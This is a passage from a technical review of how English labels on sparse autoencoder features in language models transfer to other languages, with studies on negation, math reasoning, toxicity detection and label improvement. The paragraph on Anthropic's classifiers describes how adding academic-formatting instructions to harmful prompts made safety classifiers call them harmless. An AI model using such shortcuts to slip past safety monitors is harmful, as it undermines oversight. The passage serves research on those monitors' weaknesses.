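The study also recorded which tokens activated the features, and these activations don't always match the features' effects. Gemma's feature activated on the Vietnamese and French negation words in all 150 negated sentences in each language. In Chinese, it also activated 41 times on 很 ("very") in affirmative sentences. It is less selective for negation in Chinese than in English, but changing it works about as well in both languages.

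Llama's feature is a more extreme case. In 150 negated Vietnamese sentences, the token that the paper lists as activating it most often did so only three times. In English, the full stop activated it 83 times. Yet adding the feature's direction negated 72% of the Vietnamese sentences. The feature would therefore usually work for changing Vietnamese translations, even though a search that relied on it would miss nearly all the negation.

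These results and Brinkmann and colleagues' study could both be right, although they seem to conflict. In that study, negation was one of the few categories whose overlap differed between the two models, and the negation paper describes the sharing found there as weak. But Brinkmann and colleagues compared lists of 32 features, and two languages could share the most important feature even if their lists were mostly different.

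### Swapping values between solutions to a math problem

Adding a direction forces the feature to an activation that the researcher chose, often far above its normal range, whereas swapping uses values that the model itself produced. Bogdanov and Huang used swapping in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave five models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages.

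They trained TopK SAEs, with 128 active features per token, on the models' activations during these solutions. The study tests whether a feature's value in one language can replace its value in another. It can't directly test whether an English label holds in other languages, because the features have no labels and the SAEs learned only from worked math problems.

For an English and a German solution to the same problem, the swap works like this:

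1. Choose a token in each solution, at the same distance from the end.
2. Encode the model's activity at both tokens and find the features that are active in both.
3. In the German activity, replace those features' values with the English ones. Leave the other features and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged.
4. Let the model continue, and compare its next-token prediction at the end of the solution with its original prediction.

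The difference between the two predictions is their KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical. Dividing it by the number of swapped features allows a rough comparison between models. The table gives the range across the layers tested in each model:

| Model | Active features shared between languages | Swaps that changed the most likely next token | KL divergence per swapped feature |
|---|---|---|---|
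| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% | 0.009–0.026 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% | 0.008–0.046 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% | 0.005–0.017 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% | 0.003–0.011 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% | 0.004–0.018 |

Llama's predictions changed less often than Gemma's partly because each swap replaced only about seven features in Llama but well over 100 in Gemma. Per feature, Gemma's swaps were still not the least disruptive, so the model with the most sharing between languages did not have the most interchangeable features.

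Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of SAEs with the added goal of producing similar features for the same problem in every language. This made the features more similar at nearly all of the 78 layers tested, but it did not reliably make them more interchangeable. The disruption per feature fell at only 39 layers: all 25 in Qwen, seven of 17 in Llama, seven of 20 in Phi and none of 16 in Gemma.

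Gemma's very high feature sharing is open to some doubt. The researchers trained the SAEs on rescaled activity, in which every coordinate varies by a similar amount, but ran the main swaps on the original activity. In Gemma-3-4B's negation directions, the negation researchers found one coordinate about 2,000 times as large as the median. They found nothing comparable in the Qwen or Llama models they tested. If that coordinate dominates the SAE's input, many of the same features will be active on any text.

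One of the swap study's controls fits this explanation. At Gemma's layer 21, swapping in values from a different math problem was no more disruptive than swapping in values from the same problem in another language (0.0081 and 0.0088 per feature). Bogdanov and Huang attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features whatever the problem. They also repeated some swaps with rescaled activity, but the Gemma run produced no valid swaps, so it didn't resolve the question.

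The study also has no paraphrase control, such as a second English solution in different words. Its same-language control puts a solution's own values back into it, which changes nothing by design. Some of the apparent difference between languages may therefore come from wording, or from pairing tokens from different points in the reasoning.

### Which concepts and which models

The evidence that a single feature keeps its effect across languages is strongest for negation and the start of a translation. For number, gender and tense, one feature is often enough but sometimes fails. The evidence for informal language comes from ten features acting together. A model needs all of these functions in many kinds of text. They are easier to check than most topics because, for example, a sentence is either negated or not.

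Many English labels describe topics, such as airports or mice, but none of these studies tested a topic feature. Such a feature might keep its effect even in languages where it seldom fires, as Llama's negation feature did in Vietnamese. Or its direction might have an effect only in languages whose training data often mentioned the topic. A researcher could test this by adding the "airport" direction at the same strength while the model writes in English and in Serbian, counting how often airports appear in each language, and doing the same with random features for comparison.

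More specialized behavior may carry over less well between languages. Faruna's refusal feature had the opposite effect in Arabic, which suggests this but does not clearly establish it.

Single features had more consistent effects in Gemma and Qwen than in Llama, but only the negation study compared all three models using the same procedure. It used one feature per model, and the SAEs differed in size and type. The choice of SAE can affect the result. *Multilingual Steering by Design* reports more reliable control of the output language in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with SAEs trained on multilingual text.

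Llama's 4–6% sharing in the math study is also poor evidence that the model processes languages separately. Boguraev and colleagues found shared grammatical directions in the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. In the math study, only 60 problems met the selection rule for Llama, and the study trained Llama's SAEs on about 42 of them, which is very little text for learning features that work across languages.

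The successes also come from searches in which many candidate features were rejected and only those that worked were kept. A feature picked by its English label, without testing its effect, is more like the rejected candidates than the ones that were kept.

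## Relying on English labels in multilingual work and improving them

A feature used only as a detector has to fire on the right texts, but it doesn't have to control the model's output. Single features often fail to fire on relevant Serbian texts. A detector that combines many features depends much less on any one of them or on its label.

### Toxicity classifiers trained on English

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such detectors in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They ran toxic and harmless texts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese through Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version. (The paper's description of the dataset lists French instead of German, but the results are for German.) For each text, they summed each SAE feature's activations over all tokens and recorded 1 if the total was above 1 and 0 otherwise. A logistic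 regression then learned a weight for each feature, and neither step used the features' labels.

The table shows F1 scores for Gemma-2-9B. F1 accounts for both missed toxic texts and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the Jaccard overlap between the 20 most important features of the English classifier and those of the classifier trained on the test language, along with the approximate number of shared features.

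| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.24 (8 shared) |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.21 (7 shared) |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.10 (4 shared) |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.06 (2 shared) |

The English classifier scored 0.969 on English. It remained useful in Russian but not in Chinese, where random guessing would score about 0.5 if half of the texts are toxic. The instruction-tuned model scored higher in every language, by at most 0.024.

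These losses may not come mainly from features failing to fire on foreign text. German is much closer to English than Russian is, yet the classifier did worse in German. Translating the texts into English changed the scores by no more than 0.003. If features failing to fire were the main cause, translation should have recovered much of the loss. Perhaps the datasets differ in what counts as toxic, or translation removes some of the toxicity. The inference from translation isn't firm, because the paper describes the translated condition in more than one way.

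A classifier can also use the model's raw activity, without an SAE. Gallifant and colleagues conclude that SAE features work better, but the two methods' overall multilingual scores are nearly tied. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, SAE features scored 0.794 and raw activity 0.792. In the instruction-tuned model the scores were 0.784 and 0.770, and at layer 9 raw activity was slightly ahead in both models. The scores were this close even though the SAE classifier had the advantage of using every token in each text, while the raw-activity classifier used only the last one.

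### Why a group of features can transfer when single labels fail

Suppose five features each fire on 65% of toxic Serbian texts and 5% of harmless ones. As a detector, each one misses 35% of the toxic texts. Now flag a text whenever at least two of the five fire. If their misses are independent, the chance that fewer than two fire on a toxic text is

$$0.35^5 + 5 \times 0.65 \times 0.35^4 \approx 0.054$$

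The group misses about 5% of toxic texts and flags about 2% of harmless ones. Real misses won't be fully independent, because a sentence that one feature misses is probably harder for the others too. If all five missed exactly the same texts, the group would be no better than a single feature.

Summing activations over the whole text also includes features that fired before the last token, and the classifier can give weight to any feature that correlates with toxicity, even if its label describes something unrelated.

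Features may transfer fairly well even though the top 20 lists overlap little. A feature that ranks fifth in English and thirtieth in Spanish counts as unshared, although it may work in both. When several features carry similar information, logistic regression can also favor different ones in different samples. Gallifant and colleagues didn't compare two classifiers trained on separate English samples, so part of the difference between languages may be ordinary variation between samples.

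Anthropic's interpretability team had reported a similar result in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. They tested the classifiers on prompts converted into several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. The classifier using SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activity. The team calls the work preliminary and gives no separate figures for languages, so some of the advantage may come from the encodings. The SAE's training text also contained an unusually large amount of biology.

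The same experiments showed that the classifiers used a shortcut, counting a feature that responded to instructions about academic formatting as evidence that a prompt was harmless. Adding such instructions to harmful prompts made the classifiers label nearly all of them harmless. A detector that works in a new language could have the same shortcuts there, and one way to find them is to read the texts that activate its most important features.

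### Examples from several languages

Karne suggests writing labels from examples in several languages, but hasn't tested this. It could fix labels that leave out what a feature does outside English, though it can't change which languages the feature fires on. If a feature never fires on Serbian, there are no Serbian examples to include, and the label could mention this only if the explainer's input included the fact that a search of Serbian text found nothing.

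The closest existing test is *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, whose labels came from a corpus in 15 languages. When labels were used to predict where their features would fire, the predicted firings were right 85% of the time on average but covered only 64% of the cases where the features did fire. As with the "Thailand" label, the wording mainly reflects the strongest examples, which can come from other languages. For instance, one of the study's Japanese features fires strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words.

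Taking a fixed number of examples from each language, such as five from each of eight, would keep languages with weaker activations from dropping out of the sample. Nobody seems to have compared labels made this way with English-only labels for the same features.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since labeling the study's 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost $45. Finding enough text is harder. A feature that fires on 0.006% of tokens, like Neuronpedia's "documentation links" feature, needs about 83,000 tokens to fire five times. The study had 40,000 to 120,000 tokens per language, which is plenty for features that fire on more than a tenth of the tokens in their own language. But a topic feature that fires at that 0.006% rate would fire only two to seven times, and less often if it responded weakly to the language.

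### Firing rates attached to the label

A label could include how often the feature fires on its concept in each language. This wouldn't make the feature more reliable, but users would know in which languages not to trust it.

Tian and colleagues showed that measuring such rates for thousands of features is practical, although they didn't compare languages. When they had a model write new texts resembling a feature's examples, they left the label out of the prompt because including it made the texts less likely to activate the feature. Leaving it out makes sense for judging a feature, but a user who has only the label needs to know how often texts that fit the label activate the feature.

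Ten new texts per feature are also too few to publish a rate from. If nine of them activate the feature, the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%. Many features would get no rate. In an SAE with about a million features, Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the ones they sampled because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the researchers shortened their examples. Average reliability also fell as SAEs got wider, so a rate measured on one SAE doesn't apply to another.

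Karne proposes a simpler version that flags features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. A developer could do this without an explainer by running a parallel corpus through the model once and comparing each feature's firing across languages. This is also untested, and rare features would again fire too few times to be flagged reliably.

### Several descriptions per feature

A single short label poorly describes a feature that responds to airports in English and to travel in general in Serbian. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives each feature several descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the feature's activation range, sorts them into five groups by similarity, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group from the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly.

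To score a description, the researchers generated texts that fit it and calculated how often those texts activated the feature more strongly than control texts did. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Gemma Scope SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Single description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.58 |

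The two columns use different earlier methods, because neither had descriptions for both models. On neurons, PRISM's best description scores far higher than the earlier method's, but picking the best of five after scoring them raises the result. When the researchers shuffled descriptions between neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average PRISM description was about as good as the earlier method's single description.

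PRISM showed no benefit on SAE features. The 95% interval for its best description runs from 0.45 to 0.62, which includes chance level. Each feature's five descriptions were also more alike for Gemma Scope than for the other models tested, so extra descriptions may have had less to add.

All of this used English text. With a multilingual corpus, PRISM might help with features such as the "Thailand" one, which activates on Thai text but has a label about the country. PRISM ranks texts by average activation rather than by their strongest token, so ordinary Thai text might rank high enough to get its own description. PRISM might also produce five descriptions of the same topic, one for each language, and it would take an experiment to find out.

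### SAEs trained on multilingual text

Training the SAE on more languages could change which features it learns and where it sets their thresholds. This is the only one of the four remedies that might make a silent feature fire, because the other three leave the SAE unchanged.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on Wikipedia in 21 languages, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All the SAEs had the same design, and each was trained on about 123 million tokens, or roughly six million per language in the multilingual set. Russian was one of the 21 languages, but Serbian wasn't.

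To test the SAEs on steering, the researchers calculated how a language's average feature activations differ from those of the other languages, then added that difference while the model translated a sentence. This pushed the model toward a different language from the one the prompt asked for. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language, followed by the COMET score for translation quality, at the layers the paper highlights.

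| Model and layer | Multilingual SAE | English-only SAE | Earlier public SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 54.4% / 73.6 | 52.2% / 73.2 | 45.0% / 61.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 23 | 24.3% / 58.2 | 21.7% / 55.3 | 25.3% / 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | 58.2% / 66.3 | 62.1% / 60.4 | 0.5% / 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 57.0% / 73.3 | 60.9% / 71.6 | 0.1% / 2.7 |

Multilingual training improved translation quality in all four rows, by 0.4 to 5.9 points, but in Llama the English-only SAEs produced the intended language more often. At layer 25 of Llama, which isn't in the table, the English-only SAE had much better translations (31.9 against 11.3), though both SAEs produced the intended language less than 1% of the time.

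In Llama, the gap between the researchers' own SAEs and the earlier public ones, Llama Scope, is much larger. Multilingual text can't be the main cause, because the researchers' English-only SAEs improve on Llama Scope by nearly as much. Something else about how the researchers built or trained their SAEs must matter more.

None of this tests labels, because steering a language uses a combination of many features, and an SAE could do this well even if its "airport" feature never fired on Russian. Both sets of SAEs are public, so someone could label them by the same procedure and measure miss rates on translated sentences. The comparison should start from sentences about chosen topics, since the two SAEs have different features.

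### Checking one feature

Until there is better evidence for the remedies, users can check the feature they plan to rely on. For example, an analyst might want to use a feature labeled "airport" to find Serbian posts about airports. Several of these steps follow Karne's design.

1. Before looking at any activations, decide what counts as an airport, which layer and SAE to use, and whether the feature has to fire at the last token or anywhere in the text. For finding posts, anywhere is the more useful choice.
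2. Collect about 110 English sentences that mention an airport. Choose them by subject, and include passing mentions.
3. Translate them into Serbian Cyrillic and have two native speakers check that each translation is accurate and natural and still mentions an airport. Drop the sentences that fail and convert the rest into Latin script with a program.
4. Write an English paraphrase of each sentence and have someone check it.
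5. Add unrelated sentences of similar length in both languages. Also add sentences about railway stations and harbors, to check whether the feature has a broader meaning in Serbian.
6. Run everything through the model and count how often the feature fires. Record its value before the threshold as well, which helps to distinguish a weak response from none.

Two speakers are better than one because their judgments of Serbian can differ. Karne had the validators in each pair judge 100 sentences in common. Their agreement was perfect for English but only 0.63 for Serbian, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Karne also set a rule for choosing between conflicting corrections before reading any of them, which kept the choice from favoring a particular result.

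Here are invented results for 100 texts of each kind:

| Texts | Feature fires on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| English, about airports | 91 | 84–95% |
| English paraphrases | 90 | 83–94% |
| Serbian Latin, about airports | 81 | 72–87% |
| Serbian Cyrillic, about airports | 75 | 66–82% |
| English, unrelated | 2 | 1–7% |
| Serbian Cyrillic, unrelated | 3 | 1–8% |
| English, about stations and harbors | 6 | 3–12% |
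| Serbian Cyrillic, about stations and harbors | 22 | 15–31% |

The feature is less reliable in Cyrillic than in English, and rewording doesn't explain the difference, because the paraphrases did about as well as the originals. The feature also seems to have a broader meaning in Cyrillic. The ten-point gap for Latin script is barely distinguishable from chance.

The analyst could then replace "airport" with a label that states its range:

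> This feature fires on 91% of English sentences that mention an airport, 81% of such sentences in Serbian Latin script and 75% in Serbian Cyrillic. In Cyrillic, it also fires on about a fifth of sentences about stations and harbors. Other languages and the feature's effects on output have not been tested.

The label should come with the model, layer, SAE and token rule, since changing any of them could change the rates.

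### How many sentences a check needs

Suppose the true miss rate is 10% in English and 25% in Serbian. A common standard is to use enough sentences for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number needed in each language is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two miss rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these rates,

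$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.1875)}{0.15^2} \approx 97$$

So 100 sentences are about enough, and starting with 110 leaves room to drop some. The next table shows the intervals for other numbers of sentences, assuming that the tester observes exactly 10% and 25%.

| Sentences per language | Interval around 10% | Interval around 25% | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3–30% | 11–47% | 25% |
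| 50 | 4–21% | 15–38% | 52% |
| 100 | 6–17% | 18–34% | 81% |
| 200 | 7–15% | 20–31% | 98% |

With 20 sentences, a tester would overlook this difference three times out of four. The formula treats the two sets of sentences as independent, but each translation is paired with its original, and a paired test can need fewer sentences. If the feature misses in Serbian every sentence it misses in English, about 50 pairs are enough. A tester can't know that in advance, so 100 is safer.

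Karne paid validators $125 to $200 for every 200 sentence pairs. At that rate, having two speakers each check 110 translations for one feature would cost about $140 to $220, which is cheap if an audit depends on that feature. But the SAEs Karne used for Gemma-3-27B have about a million features across its 62 layers, and checking all of them this way in a single language would cost at least $140 million. Most features would have to be checked only with automatic rates or flags, and native speakers would check only the ones that people rely on.
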